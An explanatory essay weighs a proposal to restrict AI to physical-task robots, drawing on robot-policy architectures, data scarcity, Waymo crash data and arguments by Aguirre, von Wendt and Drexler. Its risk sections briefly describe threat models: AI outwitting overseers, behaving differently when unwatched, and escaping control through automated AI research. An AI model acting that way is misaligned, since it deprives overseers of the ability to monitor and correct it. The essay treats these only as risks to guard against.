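# Limiting AI to physical-task robots: effects on risk, and the transfer of capabilities between domains

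## The proposal and the technology it concerns

Under a robots-only restriction, companies could keep developing AI for physical tasks, such as cleaning houses, laying bricks, picking fruit and carrying boxes. They could not build general cognitive systems, which are AI systems competent across many intellectual tasks, such as writing, programming, research and planning. The rule is meant to give society much of AI's economic value while avoiding most of the danger. Few authors defend the strict rule in print. Any strong case for it has to draw on the closest published arguments, which favour narrow AI (systems competent in one domain but not much outside it) or "tool AI", Anthony Aguirre's term for AI that stays a controllable tool because it does not combine high autonomy, generality and capability.

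A much better known, popular version of the idea comes from the science-fiction and fantasy author Joanna Maciejewska, who complained on social media on 29 March 2024 that AI was going in the wrong direction. "I want AI to do my laundry and dishes," she wrote, so that she could spend her time on art and writing, but she saw AI taking over the art and leaving her the chores. Upworthy's *Author explains why AI should do mundane jobs instead of art* shows the post on X, where it drew nearly three million views in under a week, and Hidde de Vries, a Dutch web specialist, quotes it from Threads. A day later Maciejewska denied wanting an actual laundry robot, though the post reads like a request for household robots. She wanted AI to take over work that people hate, and her example was doing taxes, which is cognitive work. A robots-only rule would instead separate physical work from cognitive work,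 so it would probably prohibit a good AI accountant that she would welcome.

### Restrictions on use, on training and on capability

"AI only for robots" can mean three different rules, which are easy to confuse. A use rule allows general models to exist but lets people use them only in robots. A training rule lets models learn from camera footage, joint readings and recordings of movement, but not from web text. A capability rule requires that a model be unable to do general cognitive work, wherever it runs and whatever it learned from.

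A two-armed household robot that folds laundry might run π0.7, a model from the company Physical Intelligence. Ai, Amin and colleagues (*π0.7*, 2026) built it on Gemma 3, a general vision-language model (VLM). A VLM is trained on images and text, mostly from the web, and answers in text. They then trained the model further on robot recordings, videos of people doing tasks, and more material from the internet.

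Under a use rule, this laundry robot is legal as long as nobody takes the model out and uses it for something like answering email. Under a training rule, it is illegal from the start because its weights began as those of a web-trained model. Under a capability rule, its legality is unknown until someone tests it. π0.7 is small by current standards, at about five billion parameters, and training it to move arms may have removed some of Gemma 3's abilities. Some general knowledge probably remains, though. *The Case for Physical AI Safety* (Physical AI Safety Institute, 2026) examined the internals of models of this type and found that representations of meaning survive the robot training. The robot would likely pass a test that rules out only models with dangerous skill at research or programming, but it might fail a stricter one.

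A general-purpose model can also control a robot. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, formats legal documents and designs car transmissions, and it is also good at steering robot arms. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that Astra specifies the gripper's exact positions itself and briefly led a robot-control benchmark, ahead of specialised models including an earlier one from Physical Intelligence. Astra pauses for seconds between movements and is far too large to run on board. But a laundry robot that Astra controls from a data centre satisfies a use rule, even though Astra is the most capable kind of cognitive system. According to *Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026), an existing robot needs no new sensors, motors or onboard chips for this, only a software update that gives the remote model access to the robot's sensors and motors.

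So the use rule does not remove what worries the proposal's supporters. The training rule does better, but it restricts what a model is trained on without ensuring that its abilities stay limited. If enough physical training produced general ability, the resulting model would be both legal and dangerous. The training rule's boundary is also unclear from the start, since a robot that can obey "put the red socks in the top drawer" has to learn some language. Only the capability rule matches the purpose of a robots-only restriction, and a training rule makes most sense as a way to satisfy it.

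### The older chain of perception, planning and control

Which of these rules a robot could operate under depends on what controls it. For decades engineers built robot control as a chain of separate programs. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) calls this design "see, think, act". Perception programs turn sensor signals into a description of what is around the robot and where. Planning programs use the description to choose a goal and a path towards it. Control programs drive the motors so that the robot follows the path, and correct for errors. The programs run at different speeds. In the textbook's example of a small drone, object detection runs about 30 times a second, the 3D map updates twice a second, the planner produces a new path ten times a second, and the flight controller adjusts the motors 200 times a second.

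A classical chain like this could not write an essay or plan a cyberattack, so it is the easiest kind of robot for the proposal to accommodate. But it works badly in disordered surroundings. Factories avoided this problem by engineering the surroundings along with the robot, so that every part arrives in the expected place, which isn't possible in homes. *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (2026) found that even on a laboratory bench, a classical pipeline for cable and gearbox work was functional but fragile. Small errors in estimating an object's position disrupted it, as did changes in lighting, and every stage needed tuning and reprogramming.

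Using a chain of separate modules also no longer guarantees a narrow system. *TiPToP* (2026) presents a system that separates perception, planning and execution but uses ready-made foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data, for parts of the chain. Given a written instruction and a picture, its perception module builds a 3D model of each object, proposes grasps and works out a formal goal. A planner then searches for a sequence of motions that reaches the goal without collisions.

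### One control step of a learned policy

The alternative is to replace most of the chain with one learned function, called a policy, that turns what the robot senses into its next movement. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write it as

$$\pi(A_t \mid o_t), \qquad o_t = [I_t, \ell_t, q_t], \qquad A_t = [a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+H-1}]$$

Here $I_t$ stands for the camera images at time $t$, $\ell_t$ for the instruction, and $q_t$ for the robot's state, such as its joint angles. The output $A_t$ is an "action chunk", which is the next $H$ movements. Small errors accumulate more slowly when the policy predicts a chunk at a time than when it picks each movement separately.

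Policies vary widely in size. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes specialised policies, which are light, fast networks trained for a particular task, from vision-language-action models (VLAs), which developers make by further training a VLM to output movements. A specialised policy is narrow AI. A VLA is the usual form of what the industry calls a robot foundation model, a single large model trained on varied data that controls robots across many tasks. Most of the current excitement is about robot foundation models. By the Physical AI Safety Institute's count, companies had raised over $18.7 billion by mid-2026 to build them and the humanoids to carry them.

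Google's RT-2, from July 2023, was the first VLA and is still the easiest to follow. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) describes how the model received a camera image and a question, such as what the robot should do to move a Coke can to a picture of Taylor Swift, and answered with a string of numbers like "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217". Three of the numbers gave a position for the gripper, three gave its rotation, and the last one opened or closed it. The arm moved a few inches, the camera took a new image, and the model answered again. Finishing the job could take dozens of rounds. Because movements were represented as text, a network built to predict text could predict motion with hardly any change to its design.

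Newer models divide the work between a main network and a smaller one attached to it. *RoboQuest* (2026) gives the settings for a single step of π0.5, a predecessor of π0.7. The model receives three camera views, each shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, together with the robot's state and the written task. It first writes the current subtask as text, such as "pick up the sponge". The smaller network, called the action expert, then starts from random numbers and refines them over ten rounds into a chunk of movements that fits the images, the state and the subtask. After 20 clock ticks, or one second, the model repeats the process with new images.

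Each movement in the chunk is only a few numbers. On the robots in *How to Better Train VLAs* (2026), a movement of one arm consists of target positions for seven joints and one command for the hand or gripper. The policy sends these targets to a conventional control program, kept from the last step of the older chain, which fills in the positions between them at a faster rate and passes those to the hardware.

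### World-action models

A second family of policies grows out of video. A world-action model (WAM) is a policy built on a video model that learns to predict future frames together with movements. In Kadam and Parsa's notation it learns

$$p(O_{t+1:t+k}, A_t \mid o_t, \ell_t)$$

where $O_{t+1:t+k}$ are the coming frames, or a compressed version of them. Suppose the job is to clear a table. A VLA puts out arm movements. A WAM puts out arm movements and also a prediction of how the scene will change as the dishes travel to the sink.

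*From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) describes several ways to combine the two predictions. In the most direct one, a video model generates frames of the task going well, and a separate network works out which movements would lead from the current view to those frames, so errors in the frames carry over into the movements. Generating full frames also takes a lot of compute, so other designs skip that step and pass on only the video model's internal features. Kadam and Parsa describe DreamZero, a WAM with 14 billion parameters that predicts video and movement jointly and replaces its predicted frames with real ones after each chunk. It runs at about seven steps a second.

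WAMs seem to suit a robots-only rule better than VLAs, because a video model has mostly learned how scenes change and has learned little about reasoning in words. But the difference is shrinking, so a law that permitted one architecture and banned the other would quickly be out of date. WAMs take written instructions too, and at least one recent design, UniWAM, adds a reasoning module. π0.7, a VLA, uses a small world model to generate images of the result it should aim for next.

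### Where the skill comes from

Most of a robot's skill still comes from people. In teleoperation, a person steers the robot through a task with hand controls while a computer records the camera images, the robot's state and every movement. For RT-2, Google equipped three test kitchens with 13 robots, and over 17 months its workers teleoperated them through more than 130,000 tasks. Training a model on such recordings is called imitation learning. The most common kind is behavioural cloning, which Potter (2026) explains in *How to Train Your Robot*. The model receives the images and robot state from one moment of a recording and predicts the next movements. The training program then compares the prediction with the person's movements and adjusts the model to reduce the difference. Formally, training maximises the average of $\log \pi_\theta(A_t \mid o_t)$ over the data to find the parameters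 $\theta$ that make the recorded movements $A_t$ most probable given the images and robot state $o_t$.

Teleoperation produces data that suits the robot exactly, but every hour of it requires a robot and a person, and much of the recorded data is useless. Operators often cannot feel what the robot is touching, which causes the most trouble in delicate work. Language models could be trained on data from the internet, but robots have no comparable source. This shortage is the main reason developers use general models. They first pretrain a model on a large and varied dataset, then fine-tune it on a smaller, more specific one. Training from scratch starts from random weights instead of a pretrained model, and how much this reduces a robot's performance is disputed.

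Pretraining is useful only if there is transfer, the effect of training in one domain on performance in another. RT-2 showed positive transfer, which improves performance, when it moved the can to the photograph of Taylor Swift. No robot recording had involved her, so the knowledge must have come from the web. Transfer can also be negative and harm performance. For example, attaching an untrained action expert to a VLM can damage the VLM's knowledge of language and objects, and Kadam and Parsa describe a method called "knowledge insulation" that developers use to prevent this. This complicates a capability rule, because robot builders currently work to preserve the general knowledge that such a rule would aim to remove.

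Cross-embodiment transfer is the transfer of skills between robots with different bodies, or from human hands to robots. The strictest test is zero-shot, where the model attempts a task or controls a robot for which it had no specific training. The model π0.7 folded T-shirts using a robot on which it had never been trained to fold laundry, and did about as well as expert teleoperators on their first attempts with that robot.

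### Four premises

The proposal needs all four of the following claims.

1. Physical work is valuable enough. Robots need not match everything that general AI could bring, but they must bring enough that voters, companies and governments would accept giving up the rest.

2. The gravest dangers need general cognition. The disasters that people most want to prevent, such as an AI that outwits its overseers or designs a weapon, must depend on abilities that a laundry robot lacks. It does not follow that robots are harmless, only that what they can do wrong without such abilities is of a smaller order.

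3. Engineers can build good robots without general cognition. Most of the leading robot models start from a VLM or a video model today, which shows what is convenient and leaves open what is necessary. If this premise is false, a capability rule would ban the useful robots together with the dangerous systems, and supporters would have to fall back on the use rule and its weaknesses.

4. Governments can enforce the boundary. Inspectors would have to tell a robot model from a general one, and Astra already works on both sides of the line. They would also have to deal with models that run on board the robot, as many do to avoid delays and dropped connections. Such a model is in the owner's hands, where nobody at the company that made it can watch what else the owner does with it.

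## The case for limiting AI to physical work

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) makes the most developed argument that the gravest dangers come from general AI systems. Aguirre is a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. He rates AI systems on three separate properties. Autonomy is the ability to carry out long or consequential tasks with little human oversight. Generality is the range of tasks a system can do, including tasks it was not trained for. Capability means matching human experts at whatever the system does best. Aguirre calls this third property "intelligence", so the initials spell AGI, the usual abbreviation for artificial general intelligence.

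Aguirre thinks the most acute risks come from AI systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable. The reasoning is roughly that a system lacking any one of these properties leaves people a way to stay in charge. If it isn't autonomous, someone has to read its answer and decide whether to act on it. If it isn't general, it gets stuck at obstacles outside its domain, and people know roughly what to watch for. If it isn't very capable, people can outthink it. A system with all three could pursue a goal over many steps, get around obstacles its makers never foresaw, and do this better than the people trying to stop it. So far only humans have the full combination. According to Aguirre, this is why they are so effective and why a machine that had it could replace them outright.

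The abilities of narrow systems are also easier to predict. A strong chess program makes moves that no human could have predicted, but it only plays chess. GPT-4's developers trained it to generate text, and it picked up abilities they neither intended nor expected.

Aguirre's examples make it fairly easy to place three kinds of system in the scheme. He lists robots and self-driving cars as strong in autonomy, and self-driving cars as weak in generality. He counts GPT-4 as general but neither autonomous nor expert. The chatbots of 2026 are expert at many things, so they rate higher than GPT-4. The last column gives his proposed requirements. A "safety case" is a documented argument that the risk of major harm stays below an agreed level.

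| System | Autonomy | Generality | Capability | Requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot that picks and packs | Strong | Weak | Strong only if it matches skilled human packers | At most registration, a safety case and outside audits |
| General chatbot that only answers questions | Weak | Strong | Strong | Registration, a safety case and outside audits |
| Autonomous research agent | Strong | Strong | Strong | Government approval before training, then a guaranteed limit on risk and a permanent off switch |

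The research agent's developers would also face strict liability, meaning they would pay for any harm it did even if they weren't at fault. Aguirre explicitly exempts self-driving cars because they are autonomous but narrow.

The chatbot's place in the table could change, because Aguirre counts a system as autonomous if people can easily make it so. Often this takes only some extra software that lets the model use tools and work through a list of steps. The warehouse robot's place could change too, since π0.7's zero-shot T-shirt folding already showed a little of what Aguirre means by generality. A supporter of the robots-only restriction can probably accept this, because handling any object is a different sort of breadth from doing any intellectual job, and the disaster scenarios mostly depend on intellectual work.

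### From tool AI to robots

Aguirre would allow much more than robots. His tool AI includes coding assistants, research tools and "oracles", which are smart general systems that answer questions but take no actions. But two remarks in his notes give reasons to be stricter than he is. He concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that can't easily be made autonomous. He also suggests that an expert virology system should probably face tighter rules even if it is narrow and passive.

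If autonomy is easy to add, generality is the safer property to withhold. And if a narrow system can be dangerous because of its subject, the law also has to regulate which domains AI enters. Limiting AI to physical work deals with both problems. It rules out general question-answering systems and specialised virology systems, but still allows robots that stack boxes. This is the best argument for choosing a robots-only restriction over tool AI, though Aguirre doesn't make it.

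The case for limiting AI to physical work depends on the claim that every feared route to catastrophe requires abilities a box-stacking robot doesn't need. Automated AI research is probably the most important route, because it could make the others possible. It requires programming, experimental design and judgement about results. Aguirre expects that once AI systems match human AI researchers, progress could escape human control. Hacking requires much of the same programming skill. Aguirre also worries that a malicious person who now has to hire and persuade a team of chemists to make a weapon could get the same expertise from an obedient machine. Mass persuasion requires fluent language and some understanding of what moves people. Strategic deception requires a system that can recognize that it has overseers, predict what they will check, and behave differently when they aren't looking.

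Robots could still do harm. People can arm or hack them, and a dangerous general system could use them to act in the physical world. But a supporter can reply that no such system would exist under the restriction, and that the remaining danger resembles that of other heavy machinery.

Physical work also gives people time to react, because someone has to manufacture every robot. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, relays a report that Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, wants to grow its fleet from about 4,000 cars in October 2026 to 20,000 by the end of 2027. That is fast for vehicles, but software costs almost nothing to copy, as Aguirre points out, and it crosses borders easily. Damage from a faulty robot also tends to stay near it, although a fleet running the same software could fail all at once.

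Systems limited to physical tasks are also easier to test. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. The system had only 6 of the 14 driving competencies on the researchers' list. It crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver. The researchers could discover this without putting the software into public traffic. Writing such a list for a general system is much harder because its makers don't know in advance everything it will be able to do.

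### A good future without general AI

A restriction that kept people safe could still mean giving up too many benefits. Aguirre thinks that without AGI "we may lose surprisingly little". He argues that scientists already exist and need powerful tools, not a server farm full of artificial scientists. He admits that cures would come more slowly and that this is a real loss. But he argues that if some great benefit does require AGI, people can wait until they know how to build it safely and almost everyone will still get to enjoy it, whereas a fatal mistake made in a hurry is permanent. The exceptions are people who die of something that a faster route would have cured, so the harm from waiting isn't small for everyone. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, endorses the argument on the essay's website, Keep the Future Human, writing that "we can get those enormous benefits without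 creating artificial general intelligence".

The German writer Karl von Wendt (2023), in *We don't need AGI for an amazing future*, makes a similar case from the history of technology. Cars can't fly and helicopters are impractical for a trip to the supermarket, but a world full of such specialised machines would seem magical to someone from the 17th century. He sees no sign that specialised technology is near its limit, and expects narrow AI to bring self-driving cars, automated production and cures for most diseases. His favourite example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which he thinks is worth more to humanity than language models. He also considers AlphaFold safe, unlike AGI, because it doesn't need a model of the world that includes itself and so, in his view, will never protect itself or seek power.

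Von Wendt concedes that a collection of narrow systems would be no match for a self-improving AGI and would probably be harder and more expensive to build. He also accepts that narrow AI could help people make weapons of mass destruction or run a surveillance state, and that several narrow systems working together might come to act like an AGI. He claims only that these problems look more manageable, since narrow AI mostly works through people, and societies have some experience of controlling people.

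A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum agreed with von Wendt and said the essay had met hostility on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk. The commenter drew a comparison with the body. Stem cells can become almost anything, but they are also especially likely to turn cancerous, so an adult body keeps only about 200,000 of them among more than 30 trillion cells.

The narrow route probably gives up some discoveries. Critics object that without general AI, people wouldn't know which questions to ask or which specialised systems to build. Defenders answer that a human-level AGI would be no better at this than humans are, and that a much smarter one would bring the danger back. That seems right about a single machine, but a company could run many thousands of copies of a human-level researcher, and they would surely find questions that a smaller number of humans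 missed.

Another objection is that narrow systems may not stay narrow. In the discussion of *AGI soon but narrow works better*, an online defence of the same position, one participant argues that a narrow program can only choose among paths its software already contains, so it gains no new ability until somebody writes new software. A critic replies that another optimising program may produce the AI in the first place. This problem is serious for tool AI, which permits advanced coding systems, but less so for a robots-only restriction, which would also prohibit a general system that writes the new software.

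In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described a world of bounded AI systems in detail. He expected AI to develop as a growing set of services, each performing a task for people. Translation is one of his examples. A superhuman translator could know an enormous amount about the world and still do nothing except translate. Drexler argued that because customers want tasks done, all-purpose agents "offer no compelling value" beyond what the services provide together, and that separate services have the advantage of being able to compete with and check one another.

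The usual reply is that one large model is more economical because it can do many jobs that would otherwise need separate development. The industry has largely gone that way since 2019. GPT-6 Astra, which handles both office work and robot arms, is close to the opposite of what Drexler recommended. Aguirre, who likes the modular approach, accepts that it may take more engineering effort and hopes that his proposed limits on computing power would make it worthwhile. Drexler himself listed many risks, including help for bad actors and services that make dangerous agents easier to build.

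His picture also fits a robots-only restriction less well than it first seems to. His system depends on AI that automates research and development, including the development of AI, which is the first thing supporters of the restriction would want to stop. They can still use his point about the translator, that a system can have broad knowledge without performing a broad range of tasks.

None of these writers proposes a strict robots-only rule, and there seems to be no full published defence of one. Their reasons for expecting danger from general systems also support the stricter rule quite well, but their reasons for expecting a wonderful future mostly don't apply under it. Von Wendt's best example of a benefit is AlphaFold, and Aguirre's are tools for doctors and scientists. A strict rule would ban or at least endanger all of these, so its supporters have to show that the benefits of physical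 work are enough on their own.

### Self-driving cars as a precedent

Driverless taxis are the best existing example of specialised physical AI. They act on their own where mistakes can kill people, and driving requires no skill in programming, chemistry or persuasion.

Driverless cars have also become a real taxi service. Waymo was carrying passengers in 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

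Waymo publishes its crash record and the method it uses to compare crashes per mile for its cars and for human drivers. Its data cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The crashes come from reports that federal regulators require of every company operating such cars. The human crash rates come from police crash records and estimates of total miles driven in the same areas. Waymo's researchers limited the human data to passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its taxis used, which excluded freeways, and gave more weight to the districts where the taxis drove most. They also raised the human rate of injury crashes, because people fail to report about a third of these to the police. They did not adjust the human rates of airbag or serious-injury crashes for underreporting, which probably makes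 human drivers look somewhat safer than they are.

Regardless of fault, Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. They also had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag opened and 95% fewer that seriously injured or killed someone, which works out at about three where human drivers would have had 58. There were 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86% fewer involving cyclists, and 96% fewer between vehicles at intersections. The reduction was only 48% for rear-end collisions, which include those where a human driver hits the taxi.

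A company's analysis of its own product deserves some suspicion, but other evidence supports this one. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises an early comparison at 7.1 million miles that found 80% fewer injury crashes, so the result has barely changed while the mileage has grown almost fortyfold. Insurance claims also allow a check that doesn't rely on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo's cars led to 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than human drivers. Compared with only the newest human-driven cars, which have modern driver assistance, the reductions were still 86% and 90%.

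The safety record is Waymo's, however, and Autoware's dismal test results show that other driving systems aren't necessarily as safe. Waymo's record has also been expensive. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that the Alphabet division containing Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. Nearly half the miles in Hubbard's California data carried no passenger. Investors evidently expect these figures to improve, but so far the precedent is much stronger on safety than on profit.

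Driving is also easier to automate than most physical tasks. A car has to steer, accelerate and brake, and it should almost never touch another object, whereas a household robot has to handle many different objects all day.

A more serious weakness is that driving firms have begun to build on general models. *EMMA* (2024) presents a Waymo driving model based on Gemini, Google's general model, which handles both images and text. The driving model answers questions about camera images in plain text, giving the path the car should take, the objects around it and the layout of the road. The researchers chose Gemini for its knowledge of the world and its ability to reason step by step. EMMA matched or beat the best existing systems on several benchmarks, but these results don't establish that Gemini was driving the taxis in the crash record.

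Other developers use general models in a more limited role. *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes SENNA, in which a vision-language model gives high-level guidance and a separate driving model works out the details. VLA models are now common enough in driving to have their own survey, *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025).

Aguirre wrote in a 2025 note that driving seems narrow and that fairly small systems can do it fairly reliably, but that making it reliable enough to be safe takes extensive knowledge of the real world. If that is right, a capability rule might prohibit the safest cars and permit less safe ones. The example of Drexler's translator suggests a solution, since a car could contain a great deal of general knowledge and still only drive, which would satisfy a use rule. Under a capability rule, inspectors would still have to ask what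 the model could do if someone removed it from the car.

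## The case that manual work needs general AI

A robot that can do most manual work may need so much general understanding that building it would also mean building a general cognitive system. If so, the proposal's third premise is false. Google DeepMind, the leading AI company in this field, comes close to this view. Writing for the company in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) says the potential of robotics depends on "moving past single-task automation toward general-purpose intelligence".

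### What it takes to tidy a kitchen

Suppose someone tells a robot to tidy the kitchen after dinner. The robot has to work out what the instruction doesn't spell out, such as that tidying covers the greasy pan but not the children's drawings on the fridge, and that "leave the big pot, I'm making stock" is an exception for tonight only. It needs common sense about objects to know that a wooden chopping board shouldn't go in the dishwasher, an unopened letter isn't rubbish, and a half-full glass of wine may still belong to somebody. It also has to plan, because a dishwasher full of clean plates has to be emptied before it can take dirty ones, and to recognise when the job is done.

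Other steps need only physical skill, such as gripping a wet glass or pressing on a sponge hard enough to remove dried sauce. A specialised policy could probably learn each of these. The steps in between are harder because no list of rules, with one for chopping boards and another for letters, would cover everything people leave in kitchens. They require broad knowledge of what objects are for and what people usually want, and a chatbot uses the same knowledge to answer questions about almost anything.

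Robots were still well short of this in February 2026, when Rivière and Denain (2026) reviewed the evidence in *Where Autonomy Works*, written for the research group Epoch AI. They split kitchen cleaning into loading and starting the dishwasher, washing items and putting them away, and clearing debris from surfaces. No robot could do all three. Figure's humanoid robot loaded plates and glasses but not small cutlery. Physical Intelligence's robots wiped counters and filled cabinets, sometimes in homes not in their training data, but nobody had tested how they coped with unfamiliar dishes or a nearly full dishwasher. Figure had connected its robots to OpenAI's models to help them keep track of their progress, so at least one developer has already used a general model to make up for part of what its robots lacked.

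The kitchen example is good evidence that household robots need broad knowledge, but much weaker evidence that they need deep knowledge. Someone can be an excellent housekeeper without being able to program or design an experiment, so a lenient capability rule might still allow such robots. In practice, though, broad knowledge usually comes from a model trained on the web, which also learns a lot of other things.

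### The shortage of robot data

Developers rely on that source mainly because robot data is scarce. 董, in *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年*, cites Yao Maoqing, a partner at the Chinese robot maker AgiBot who also runs a company that supplies robot data. At a forum in Shanghai in July 2026, Yao estimated that the industry has less than one ten-thousandth as much robot data as the leading language models train on, whether measured in hours or tokens (the small units into which models divide their data). He thinks developers may need about 100 million hours of robot data before a robot can follow open-ended instructions out of the box and complete common tasks 70 to 80% of the time.

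Dyna Robotics, which has more data than most companies, told the same forum that it had a little over 200,000 hours. Collecting 100 million hours by teleoperation would take about 50,000 people working full time for a year. Yao profits if the industry believes it needs far more data, but others describe the same shortage. Vedder calls the field "science rich and data poor" in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*.

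Robots can't easily make up the difference through practice. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* describes an "arm farm" that Google once ran, where robots attempted tasks around the clock, and says Google later closed it. A language model can retry a maths problem for almost nothing, but each attempt by a robot takes time, and a failed one may break something.

A web-trained model fills part of the gap. It can already recognise a sponge and describe its use, so it needs robot recordings only to learn the movements. This clearly reduces the amount of recording needed, and controlled tests can measure by how much. A rule against web-trained models would force companies to gather ordinary knowledge about the world through robot recordings, the most expensive method available.

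However, robots lack data about movement and contact most of all, and web text contains very little of it. Xu Danfei of Georgia Tech told the forum that his team had collected about 20,000 hours of first-person video of people at work. Such video can capture actions that teleoperation tends to miss, like kneading dough or opening a door with an elbow. Xu warned that it can't replace robot recordings, because human and robot bodies differ. Still, a robots-only restriction could allow both kinds of data, and it would mainly cut developers off from the knowledge that was cheapest to get.

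### General models as planners and engineers

General models already direct robots. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a Google vision-language model (VLM) that serves as a robot's "high-level brain". It talks with people, splits a job into steps and passes each step to a vision-language-action model (VLA). It watches the video feed to decide when to start the next step, and it can search Google during a job. Judging progress is difficult. In Google's test, the model had to place video frames in one of five bands between 0 and 100% complete, and it was right 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The other leading models Google tested did worse.

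Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, measured how much a general model adds in this role (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026, *Claude plays robotics*). They used a simulated arm and kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. A VLA called MolmoAct proposed each movement, and a general model could accept, edit or replace it. On 40 familiar tasks, MolmoAct did better alone than with any of the general models tested, partly because they overrode good movements. On three new tasks that the researchers devised and MolmoAct never completed alone, several of the general models sometimes succeeded, and Claude Mythos Preview solved a significant share.

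The size of the benefit is uncertain because each model had only 36 trials on the new tasks, but the results fit the kitchen argument quite well. A general supervisor either doesn't help or makes things worse on tasks the robot already knows, but it helps with new situations, which come up all the time in a home.

General models can also do the engineering that gets a robot working. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes an August 2025 experiment that randomly split eight Anthropic employees, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four and gave each team a four-legged robot. Only one team could use Claude. The teams first steered their robots to a beach ball with the manufacturer's controller. They then had to connect their own computers to the robot's camera and lidar (a laser distance sensor), write a program to drive it, and get it to find and fetch the ball by itself.

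The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the Claude team took about half the time. Most of its advantage came from connecting to the robot and its sensors, where the other team believed wrong information online and eventually needed a hint from the organisers. The team without Claude was faster at some things, including writing its control program. Neither team got its robot to fetch the ball autonomously. The experiment had only two teams and lasted one day. All the participants normally used Claude every day, so the team working without it was probably worse off than people who had never had it.

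In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated most of the tasks with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, working almost alone. A researcher plugged in a laptop, typed the first prompt and approved commands. They left out the tasks that required a person to hold a controller.

| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Opus 4.7 alone (average of three trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the four programming tasks both teams finished | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
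| Lines of code written | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |
| Autonomous fetching | Failed | Failed | Failed |

Opus 4.7 got the robot behind the ball but couldn't control the push precisely enough to bring it back. The researchers attribute the improvement to general scaling, since Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve robotics skills.

Project Fetch is evidence about how robots are built more than about what a finished robot needs to contain. The robot could already walk when it arrived, and the finished code can run without Claude. Human engineers can do the same work, but much more slowly. A strict robots-only restriction would remove AI assistants like Claude, which would delay robots and make them more expensive, even where the finished robot needs no general model.

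### What AI companies are choosing to build

Developers' decisions are another argument that manual work needs general AI. Google DeepMind builds its robot models on Gemini, and other makers of general models are now entering robotics too. InternetUA's *Китайські компанії DeepSeek і Moonshot розробляють фізичний ШІ для роботів* (2026) relays a Financial Times report from 4 December 2026 that DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of China's leading AI labs, are hiring researchers for physical AI, meaning AI that acts on the world through motors. Their competitors Z.ai and MiniMax are also recruiting. The founder of Unitree, a large Chinese robot maker, said in October that GPT-6 had already contributed to breakthroughs in task planning and navigation.

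DeepSeek has also invested in Unitree. According to 凤凰网's *教完聊天教干活* (2026), DeepSeek received about 2% of Unitree's shares, worth some $21 million, when the company went public in August, and the two agreed to work together on models for humanoid robots.

These companies know the technology well, so their choices deserve some weight. But a company that already owns a general model will naturally look for robot work that suits it. Some also want more than useful robots. DeepSeek describes the ability to understand and change the physical world as a key step towards artificial general intelligence on its careers page, according to Global Times' *Giving AI models bodies* (2026). That is close to the embodiment hypothesis, the idea that general intelligence depends on having a body that acts in the world. A company pursuing general intelligence in this way would build general models for robots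 even if narrow ones did the chores equally well.

Specialist robot companies are more divided. Rivière and Denain found that every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks used broad pretraining, but not all started from language. Generalist AI pretrains on recordings of real robots, and Skild AI on huge numbers of simulations with many robot bodies. The industry seems to agree that robots need varied training, which is a weaker claim than that they need a model with general language abilities.

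### Moravec's paradox

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that it was easier to make a computer play checkers like an adult than to give it the perception and movement of a one-year-old, an observation now known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution had refined the senses and movement over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent, so people move without effort and don't notice how hard it is. In an example from ifeng.com (凤凰网), an AI that writes a shopping list handles only words, but one that fetches a cup from the kitchen must locate the cup, avoid obstacles, control a mechanical hand and adjust whenever something changes.

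Opponents of the restriction can use the paradox to argue that manual work only looks simple, and that a machine able to do it would be a very sophisticated AI. But the paradox also suggests that manual skill is a separate problem from reasoning. If so, robots may need separate training in movement, and better reasoning wouldn't help them much.

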